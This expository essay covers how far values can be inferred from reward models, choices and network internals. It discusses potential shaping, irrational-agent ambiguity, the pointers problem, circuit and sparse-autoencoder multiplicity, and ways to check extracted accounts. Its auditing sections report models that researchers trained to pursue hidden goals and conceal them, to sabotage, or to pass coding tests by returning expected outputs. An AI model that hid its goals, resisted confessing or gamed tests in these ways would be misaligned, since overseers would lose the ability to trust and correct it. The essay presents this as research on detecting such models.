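Take an invented patient who is at home, in hospital or recovered. At home and in hospital she can either stay or move on to the next state, and recovery is final. With γ = 0.9, here are three reward functions that differ only by potential shaping:

| Step | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
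| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Go from home to hospital | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Stay in hospital | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Go from hospital to recovery | 1 | −4 | 0 |

Under reward A, the patient values recovery. Reward B comes from A by setting Φ to 5 for the hospital and 0 for home. Read literally, it implies that the patient loves being admitted and hates getting well. Setting Φ to 1 for the hospital and 0.9 for home instead gives reward C, under which she cares only about avoiding delay.

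Going straight through to recovery is nevertheless the best choice under all three. It is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under A, 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 under B, and 0 under C. Staying at home for ever is worth 0 under A and B and −0.9 under C, so going straight through is better by 0.9 in each case.

The potential the agent gains on entering a state cancels the potential it loses on leaving. Over a whole episode, the total reward changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. For a chatbot that writes a response word by word, the starting state is the prompt, so this change is another example of c(x).

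Potential shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment, so it doesn't affect predictions of an ideal agent's actions, even if the roads or the hospital change. If the patient cares only about how her whole journey compares with the alternatives, A, B and C are arguably just three notations for the same preference, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But A and B differ on whether a day that ends with admission to hospital is good in itself, and people have opinions about that.

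### Which data leave which ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind of evidence would leave open even if there were an infinite amount of it. Some of their results, slightly simplified, are:

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy behaviour, with better actions more likely | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes |
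| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potential shaping with the same Φ for all starting states, and rewards for steps that never occur |
| Choices between lotteries over whole histories | The same, and the overall scale |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |

Comparisons of fragments are the most informative. Someone who compares going into hospital with staying at home, as isolated steps, should be indifferent under A and strongly prefer hospital under B. But this requires them to judge each step without considering where it leads, and someone who prefers hospital may just be expecting to recover.

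Noise in people's choices helps us infer how much better one option is than another. If someone always picks the better option, we can infer only the order. If she picks it 60 per cent of the time in one case and 95 per cent in another, we can also infer how much better it is in each. Without noise, comparisons of fragments cannot determine at least the overall scale of the rewards, and in some environments they determine almost nothing except the order. However, noise helps in this way only if it follows the assumed formula exactly, and human errors probably don't.

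The ambiguity about outcomes is the most troubling for a theory of value. Suppose a treatment works half the time. One reward function gives 2 for success and −1 for failure, and another gives −1 for success and 2 for failure. Both make the treatment worth 0.5 on average, so we cannot tell from a patient's decision to accept it which function is hers. If doctors improve the success rate to 90 per cent, the treatment becomes worth 1.7 under the first function and −0.7 under the second, so a patient with the second function would refuse it because it succeeds too often.

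Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward function learned from behaviour in one environment can be practically unconstrained wherever actions have different outcome probabilities in another environment. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome and not just on the action. Observing people in several environments, or asking them to compare outcomes directly, would reduce the problem.

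### Choosing the simplest equivalent reward

If many reward functions are equivalent, researchers could pick the easiest one to read. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) do this by training a small network to find the potential Φ that makes a learned reward as simple as possible. One measure of simplicity is the average absolute size of the rewards, which favours functions that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth functions.

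They first tested this on a grid of 100 squares with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. They disguised the reward with several potentials, including a random one that made the reward look like nonsense, and the method recovered a reward close to the original. The method also simplified rewards that networks had learned for a standard task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley.

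The results for learned rewards in the grid were much worse. Rewards learned from simulated preferences still looked very noisy after the simplification, and rewards learned from demonstrations differed even more from the original. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the learned rewards differed from the right one by more than shaping. This makes the method useful for finding errors, since any difference that shaping cannot remove is probably a real error.

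The simplest account can still be the wrong one. In the patient example, the absolute rewards for the four steps add up to 1 for A, 9 for B and 0.19 for C. By the first measure, the absurd reading, B, is therefore the least simple, but C, in which the patient only dislikes delay, is simpler than A, in which she wants to recover. Counting nonzero rewards would make A, which has one, simpler than C, which has two, but the training method needs a measure that changes gradually. Jenner and Gleave suggest showing the user the simplest version under each of several measures. This is sensible, but the user then chooses between them using some prior idea of what people value.

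The method preserves differences that affect behaviour. If a climber would turn down a helicopter ride to the summit, no potential can turn her reward into one for reaching the summit, because the two rewards lead to different actions.

### The same behaviour from opposite values

All of this assumes that people pursue what they value fairly well, apart from random slips. Without that assumption the ambiguity becomes much worse. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, which contains what the person values, and a planner p, which turns values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour,

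π = p(R)

and has to work out both parts.

Consider a man who smokes every evening and tells his friends that he wants to stop. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always chooses what he values most | He values smoking and complaining about it |
| Always chooses what he values least | He hates both |
| Follows a fixed habit whatever the reward | He values nothing |
| Mostly sensible, but addicted | He wants to stop |

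More observation would not help to choose between the pairs of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the pairs still fit that behaviour equally well. What the person says to friends is also behaviour, so each pair can account for it.

The same problem appears in the formula behind reward models once it includes a number β for how rationally people choose:

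σ(β[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]) = σ((−β)[(−r(x, y₁)) − (−r(x, y₂))])

The left side describes people who tend to pick what they value, while the right side describes people who value the opposite and tend to pick what they dislike. Developers avoid the second reading by treating β as positive, which assumes that raters pick a response because they think it is better. This assumption is more plausible than its opposite, but it makes the reward model record raters' systematic mistakes as things they value.

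The usual way to choose between theories that fit the same data is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces each pair. The rational pair and its anti-rational opposite differ by only two minus signs, so their programs are almost equally long. The fixed habit needs little more than a program that generates the behaviour, and so does a rational planner whose reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

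The fixed habit is never much longer than the believable account, because its program can generate the behaviour in the most efficient way available. The program can even calculate the behaviour from the believable planner and reward, then record that the person values nothing. The argument does not extend to replacing the laws of physics with a list of everything that ever happens, which physicists reject because it is far longer than the laws.

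Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the believable account is longer than its rivals, because it has to specify the exact strength of every bias. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this conjecture with examples but don't prove it. Even if it is false, the accounts would still be roughly tied on simplicity.

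Further assumptions about how people reason can resolve this ambiguity. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) argues that someone who knows both the behaviour and the planner can deduce the reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) adds that a correct model of people's irrationality can reveal more about what they want than assuming they are rational. For example, a perfectly rational commuter would always take the faster train, whether she cared about the time slightly or a great deal. If a commuter sometimes forgets, but forgets less often when she cares more, then how often she forgets indicates how much she cares.

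Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such assumptions are possible. People often reach the same conclusions about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must already share some assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as reasonable and observation alone cannot establish them. One might be that what people say after calm reflection reveals more about their values than what they do at midnight. Evidence about the brain could also rule out some pairs, since it would be surprising to find a brain that carefully ranked its options and then chose the worst. But researchers would still have to decide which brain signals count as values and which as errors.

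All the pairs predict the same next choice by a rater, but they differ about what would help the smoker. A shopkeeper who accepts the first pair will sell him cigarettes, and a doctor who accepts the last will help him stop. An explicit account of values extracted from choices therefore has to include its assumptions about human error, and a reader who rejects those assumptions can reasonably reject the account.

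### Values about things that people infer

Another difficulty remains even if people are perfectly rational. Wentworth points out in *The Pointers Problem* that people mostly value things they infer rather than observe. For example, they want their friends to *be* happy, not just to smile. Happiness, trees and other people are variables in a person's model of the world, and her choices reveal only her estimates of them.

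Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of several possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The pictures don't show it, so she gives that world the same rank as a similar one without the genocide.

Suppose she values a world with a genocide at −100 and one without at 0, and that when the pictures she sees look ordinary, she still suspects a genocide with 1 per cent probability. A peaceful world and a world with a hidden genocide look the same to her, so she gives both an expected value of −1. She gives −100 to a third world, where mass graves appear on the news. A system that learned from her rankings could infer that she wants genocides kept out of the news, and it would still predict her rankings perfectly.

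Reward models have much the same problem, because they learn from what raters notice in a response. If raters can't detect a false claim, their choices look the same as those of people who don't care whether it is false.

Asking people to rank the system's *actions* instead would not solve the problem. Wentworth objects that people cannot foresee all the consequences, and that some actions involve concepts they lack. Someone from before modern science, for example, would not have understood genetic engineering. Some values may also never affect a choice. A person can hope that strangers she will never meet or influence are happy, but nothing she does will reveal that hope.

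The hardest case is a human concept that matches nothing in the AI system's model of the world. Suppose a woman wants ghosts to be happy. If the system uses her model, its predictions will be worse. If it uses its own, that model may contain no ghosts, so her wish may not refer to anything. To say what would satisfy her, someone has to specify what her concept corresponds to in a model she doesn't share.

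Wentworth hopes that many concepts are natural abstractions, so that any good model will contain something close to them. This is plausible for trees, but he grants that it fails for ghosts.

A review published below *The Pointers Problem* suggests a more formal solution. The person's original categories stay fixed, and every new model of the world must come with a function ι that translates its states into those categories. If r is the value that the person gives to each original category, the value of a state s in the new model is

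r(ι(s))

Someone who valued clean water before anyone knew about molecules can then keep valuing it, because ι classifies each arrangement of molecules as clean water or something else. The original categories must be loose enough to fit many possible worlds. The review also leaves open what to do about rival hypotheses that no observation can distinguish. One translation might map "happy" to contentment and another to a convincing appearance of it, and if the person could never detect the difference, her choices would fit both.

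Another response is to follow how people revise their own values. Someone who learns that there are no ghosts may stop lighting incense for them, or carry on because it reminds her of her grandmother. Most of her other values don't involve ghosts and can stay as they are, so the problem looks manageable in this case. It could be harder for concepts such as moral desert or free will, on which much moral thinking depends. Philosophers disagree about whether these concepts refer to anything, and people who change their minds about them don't all revise their values in the same way.

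### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking inside a model can settle what it has learned when its choices alone cannot. They used networks so small that they could check vast numbers of possible explanations.

One network had learned "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One way to calculate this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, or only the second. Both methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so they are rival explanations of what the network does.

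The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that give all the right answers when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they then found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps that fitted the neurons' activity, or more than 45,000 interpretations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate methods of calculation and looking for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect only if changing those neurons affected the answer exactly as the method predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method, so passing this strict causal test did not show that an explanation was the only one.

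Larger networks had more circuit interpretations. The median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

One reply is that the explanations may differ less than they appear to. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five small language models that were copying sequences of words. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The method seemed to pick slightly different parts of one mechanism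 each time.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that this holds in general. He searched for the circuit that GPT-2, an early language model, uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". He repeated the search with thousands of combinations of settings taken from published software. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. About 48 per cent of the results attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44 per cent to late ones. Agreement between circuits on which sentences they completed correctly was barely above chance.

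But the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so many of them barely explained the behaviour. The largest were right 95 per cent of the time and gave matching results on 92 per cent of sentences. The two studies also differ in that Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method, while Mahale mostly changed the method. Both studies may be right about their own case, and Mahale's covers only one model and one task.

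The features that researchers find in reward models are ambiguous too. Suppose a response activates a direction d₁ for honesty with strength a, and a direction d₂ for kindness with strength b. The same activations can also be written as

a·d₁ + b·d₂ = ½(a + b)·(d₁ + d₂) + ½(a − b)·(d₁ − d₂)

The right-hand side has one feature for honesty and kindness together and another for honesty at the expense of kindness. Both sides have the same activations and therefore the same score, but they suggest different lists of what the model rewards. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find a description with few active features, which is enough to choose between the descriptions in many such cases but not all.

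In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large autoencoders on the same layer of a Llama model, changing only the random seed. The autoencoders shared only 30 per cent of their features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that this is less serious than it sounds, because the features that recur across runs carry most of the useful information. The others have little effect individually, and partly reflect structure that every run captures but divides up differently. Researchers who want to list what a reward model rewards should therefore train several autoencoders and rely on the features that recur.

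Stricter rules for matching a network to an explanation would also reduce the number of explanations that fit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that without any limit on how complicated the match can be, practically any network can be matched to any algorithm. Researchers usually allow only linear matches, in which a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a clear exception in a large pretrained language model, although exceptions exist in small networks. *Position* (2026) lists the assumptions behind each common method and argues that researchers should state them. One such assumption is that editing one part of a network does not activate a route that is normally dormant. Like normative assumptions about people, these assumptions are needed for the evidence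 to support a single account.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that predicts and controls a network may be good enough. For "exclusive or", it makes no practical difference which explanation is right, because they all give the same output for each of the four possible inputs. A theory of value could tolerate the same ambiguity, because it is about people and doesn't depend on which neurons did the calculation.

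A reward model has unlimited possible inputs. Suppose one account of its scores is that flattery is bad because it misleads people, and another is that flattery is bad because it wastes their time. The two accounts could predict the same scores for every response researchers have tested but different scores for a brief, false compliment.

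## Checking an account without an answer key

A reward model's score for a brief, false compliment could help show which of the two accounts of flattery describes the model better. But the score could not show what is wrong with flattery, because the model may have learned something false from its raters.

An extracted account can be true of the model but false of human values or agency, or the reverse, so each needs its own check. The reward model that Riggs studied treated links as making an answer worse, but that doesn't reflect something people value. The Moral Machine formula predicts people's choices well, but nobody has shown that the network it imitates calculates anything similar.

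Nobody has an answer key for either question. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that researchers have no ground truth even for the concepts a language model uses. There is also no agreed list of human values to compare a rubric with. The available tests are substitutes for an answer key, and most are mainly relevant to one of the two questions.

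### Planting the answer

Researchers can make their own answer key by training a goal into a model and asking people who don't know the goal to find it. In 2025, Anthropic ran such an audit on a model whose hidden goal was to exploit the biases of reward models.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic planted the goal. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favouring chocolate in recipes and needless decimal places in numbers. It then used examples and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit these biases and hide its objective. Hiding the objective was consistent with the goal, because one supposed bias was to give extremely low scores to responses admitting that flaws in training might affect a chatbot's behaviour.

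*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model and three found the goal. One successful method was to inspect the features of a sparse autoencoder. The teams had considerable help here, because Anthropic had trained the autoencoder on the model's own activations and on the invented documents. Unusual prompts also helped reveal the goal. When the model had to continue a third-person description of an assistant behaving strangely, 11.4 per cent of its continuations revealed something about reward model biases, compared with 1.2 per cent when it had to write the user's next message instead of its own.

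Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. Their version also exploited five biases that appeared in the documents but not in the later training, so "does whatever reward models supposedly like" describes it better than a list of habits. Both kinds of unusual prompt failed on it. But an autoencoder made for the original Llama had a feature that was active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or urging people to vote. In the original Llama, that feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so a label written for that model would have hidden the feature's new role. Nobody audited the replication, and it is unclear whether the feature would have revealed the goal.

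Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that attempted the original audit. A single agent found the goal 13 per cent of the time and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key. Anthropic had used this audit to develop the agents, so the figures may be too favourable.

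Audits also need to include benign models, because an auditor who suspects every model will find many planted goals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mixed two benign models with three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

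*AuditBench* covers many more cases, with 56 models that combine 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training a model not to confess to them. The behaviours include flattery, a preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. The auditor is a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which makes ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right.

With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Tools that automatically tried many varied prompts raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or edited activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four points on models with the stronger training against confession. Pushing activations towards honesty was particularly harmful because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have. *Introspection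 Adapters* (2026) describes a method that trains models to report their own learned behaviours. It reached 59 per cent on the same benchmark, compared with 44 per cent for the best method that used the model's internals.

These modest scores are still better than an auditor could expect without the key, because an auditor with ten guesses about a reward model's values would have to work out which one was right. An auditor may also find a relevant feature and still not reach the right guess. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the auditor didn't learn how the model used them and went on asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

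The answer key can be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the benchmark's models, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did.

### Would the same methods find values nobody planted?

Planting a goal can leave traces that ordinary learning would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 planted models with those of the original models. The differences revealed what researchers had planted, even on seemingly unrelated text.

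Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An AI investigator using an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average. It succeeded only 10.8 per cent of the time when the researchers had blended the quirk into a chatbot's normal preference training, and 16.3 per cent of the time when the model had acquired the quirk by imitating another model's responses.

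Human values in a reward model probably resemble the harder cases, because the model learns them from many kinds of comparisons and nobody adds a value such as honesty in a separate step. The base model is only a partial reference point, since it has already learned a lot about people from text. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that a planted model's activations and written reasoning look natural, which should make the tests more realistic. But a planted goal can be stated in one sentence, which may not be true of human values. Finding planted goals is therefore only a minimum requirement, though a method that fails it is unlikely to find human values.

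Researchers can also start one step earlier, with simulated raters who choose by a known rule, and check whether the extracted account recovers that rule. This tests the whole route from values to account, so it is also relevant to the second question. Inverse constitutional AI often recovered simple rules about cats and ice cream, while Jenner and Gleave got only a noisy version of a simple reward from simulated preferences. However, simulated raters have only the values and errors that researchers give them, and real raters may differ in ways nobody thought to simulate.

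### Predicting new cases

If nobody planted a behaviour in a model, researchers can still test an account of it by using the account to predict what the model will do in new situations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for suitable cases. An AI investigator looks through a model's responses for something unexpected, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

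Karvonen and colleagues then had other AI models predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Some of these models saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a third tool that describes activations in words. None of the tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped in audits of planted models. The tools' output usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, the third tool's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

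A planted goal often shows up in a model's activations as something out of place, such as a representation of a secret word when the conversation never mentions it. But the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so finding it in the activations reveals little. For example, a reward model that reads a flattering response may well represent the flattery whether or not it affects the score.

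Asking the model to explain itself does not avoid the problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the predictions became much more accurate. But a different model trained on the same results predicted the changes just as well, so there was no sign that the models had special access to their own workings.

Correct predictions can be evidence that an account describes the model or that it describes people, depending on whether it predicts the model's behaviour or people's choices. The strength of this evidence also depends heavily on which cases the researchers pick, since two accounts of flattery might make the same predictions about ordinary compliments.

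### Changing a feature, and the untrained control

If a reward model penalises flattery through a certain feature, switching that feature off should raise the scores of flattering responses and leave other scores unchanged. This tests only whether the account describes the model correctly.

A successful intervention can also mislead researchers about the model. One common type of intervention copies activations from one run of the network into another. Suppose a network completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and researchers think certain activations carry the repeated name. If they replace those activations with ones from a sentence that repeats "Mary", and the network now answers "John", the intervention has worked as predicted.

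Researchers often locate such activations by training a map from the network's activations to the steps of their proposed explanation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, complicated maps made these interventions succeed 100 per cent of the time on language models with random weights. An untrained network has not learned the task, so the success must have come from the map. As training progressed, simpler maps became sufficient. The simplicity of the map may therefore be better evidence for an explanation than the success rate.

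This is a good reason to run every method on an untrained network as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this control. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Similarly, a probe on a randomly initialised language model could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, because even random weights pass on some information about which words are in the text.

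Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same problem with sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. A language model then labelled the features, and in many settings its labels predicted where the features were active about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. But the random copies' features mostly responded to one or a few particular words. In the trained models, features became less tied to particular words in later layers, which suggests some were more abstract.

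Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as normal ones on three standard tests:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing for concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the network's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

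They also made an answer key by building artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Their autoencoders reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in these activations, but three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common. An autoencoder with this weakness could easily miss a consideration that rarely comes up, such as betrayal, even if it matters a lot to people.

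If autoencoder features correspond to a model's own concepts, they should help researchers train classifiers, especially when examples are few or labels are unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks and found that adding probes built on these features to a set of standard methods brought no overall improvement.

For a reward model, researchers should also run the method on the base model. If the method extracts the same "values of the raters" before and after preference training, the account probably doesn't describe the raters. Passing these controls shows that training put something into the network, but the researchers may still have described it incorrectly.

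### Agreement between models

If several models yield the same account, it is unlikely to be an accident of one network. How much this adds depends on how independent the models are. Suppose that a method extracts a certain account from 80 per cent of models if the account is true, and from 20 per cent if it is false. (The figures are invented.) Agreement among three fully independent models then multiplies the odds that the account is true by

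(0.8 / 0.2)³ = 64

If the three models' results always match, they count as one model, and the odds are multiplied by only 4.

Existing language models are far from independent in their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar preference training and similar designs as possible causes.

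Shared errors also weaken methods in which one language model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

If models agree on an account of human values, there is a serious possibility that they all picked up the same bias from the same web pages. Researchers could test this by training models on text from separate communities or centuries and seeing which parts of the account recur. For agency, they could avoid human writing by training networks on different physical and biological systems.

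The internal representations of different networks are also less alike than they once seemed. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, more capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, which is close to what Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that much of the apparent convergence was an artefact of the networks' width and depth. After correction, the items most similar to a given item still tended to be the same across models, but there was little evidence that the models shared an overall arrangement. For example, two models might both place flattery close to insincerity but differ in how far they place either from cruelty. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures used for these two findings differ in what they compare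 as well as in scale.

Models can also agree on a verdict for reasons that people would not give. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), leading models agreed with each other on moral verdicts 91.2 per cent of the time, and human annotators did so 88.1 per cent of the time, but the models appealed to the various moral grounds in different proportions than the people did. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models relied on different moral foundations from one another and from a nationally representative sample of people, and that the differences grew as models became more capable.

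### Endorsement on reflection

People can also judge an account of their values directly. The philosopher John Rawls described the best-known method for this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People start from their considered judgements, the ones they make when they are calm, informed and have nothing to gain, such as that slavery is wrong. They then look for principles that would explain these judgements. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, they may revise either one. They continue until their principles and judgements fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

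A woman who reads the term for criminals in the Moral Machine formula might reject it because she thinks stealing doesn't make anyone's life less valuable. She then has to consider whether a driver who caused a crash on purpose has the same claim to be rescued as his victims. If she hesitates, she may narrow her principle or decide that her hesitation was only anger. Either way, she can give a reason for each change she makes to the account. Language models could help by searching for cases where a principle conflicts with her judgements.

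Critics such as Richard Brandt and Peter Singer objected that reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements until they agree, may only make people's prejudices more systematic. A slave owner could make his principles and judgements fully consistent, but that wouldn't make them credible if the judgements he started from were not. The objection applies especially to an account that researchers extract from people's choices and then ask the same people to approve.

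Norman Daniels developed the usual reply from a distinction Rawls had drawn. The equilibrium has to be *wide*, meaning people must also consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them, and fit their principles to what they know about psychology, history and society. The slave owner probably relies on false beliefs about the people he enslaves and exempts himself from treatment he would never accept. Scientists also start from observations that a later theory may lead them to reject.

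Critics can answer that scientists can explain why eyesight is usually reliable, while nobody has an equally good explanation for moral judgement. But it is hard to see what a moral theory could start from other than moral judgements. Singer has favoured principles that seem self-evident on reflection, but finding a principle self-evident is also a judgement. Wide reflective equilibrium can still reach a wrong answer, but it gives people many more chances to notice a prejudice than approving a list of principles would.

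People's endorsement of an account is not evidence that it describes the model accurately. Karvonen and colleagues often found their investigator's explanations compelling, but thought many were probably partly wrong or missed important causes. People may also approve of a principle because it is well phrased. "Respect the user's autonomy" would probably win more support than many of the decisions an executor could base on it, so people need to judge the decisions as well.

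It is also unclear whose endorsement should count. Two people who reflect carefully may reach different equilibria, and Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same one. Populations already disagree in preference datasets about matters such as refusals. If half of a population thinks that doctors must always tell dying patients the truth, and the other half thinks that the family should decide, an account that averages the two might recommend telling half the patients, which nobody endorses. Keeping only the principles that every group accepts would avoid this, but might leave too few to settle hard cases. A vote would settle them, but someone has to decide who votes and whether a majority may overrule a minority. Separate accounts for separate groups would at least keep the disagreement visible.

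Language models are poor substitutes for people who haven't been asked to endorse an account. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared how people and models divide over moral dilemmas. The models matched people well when people mostly agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the share of GPT-based models' responses giving each verdict differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. The models also drew on a narrower set of values. Their ten most common values accounted for 81.6 per cent of their reasons, while people's ten most common accounted for 35.2 per cent. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested models on dilemmas in several languages and found only sparse and inconsistent links between their decisions and the values of the corresponding communities.

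The tests bear on the two questions as follows:

| Test | Is the account true of the model? | Is it true of human values or of agency? | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a planted goal | Checks the method on a known answer | Only if researchers plant values in simulated raters | Planted goals may be unusually easy to find |
| Predicting new cases | Yes, if it predicts the model's behaviour | Partly: it can test accounts of what people choose or how agents respond | Rival accounts may agree on every case tested |
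| Changing a feature | Yes | No | A flexible method can succeed on an untrained network |
| Running the method on an untrained network or base model | Rules out some false findings | A base model can show that an account doesn't come from the raters | Passing doesn't show that the description is right |
| Comparing models | Shows that the account is not peculiar to one network | Weakly, unless the models learned from separate data | Shared training data can produce shared errors |
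| Endorsement on reflection | No | Yes for values, much less for agency | People may share a prejudice, like the wording or disagree with those nobody asked |
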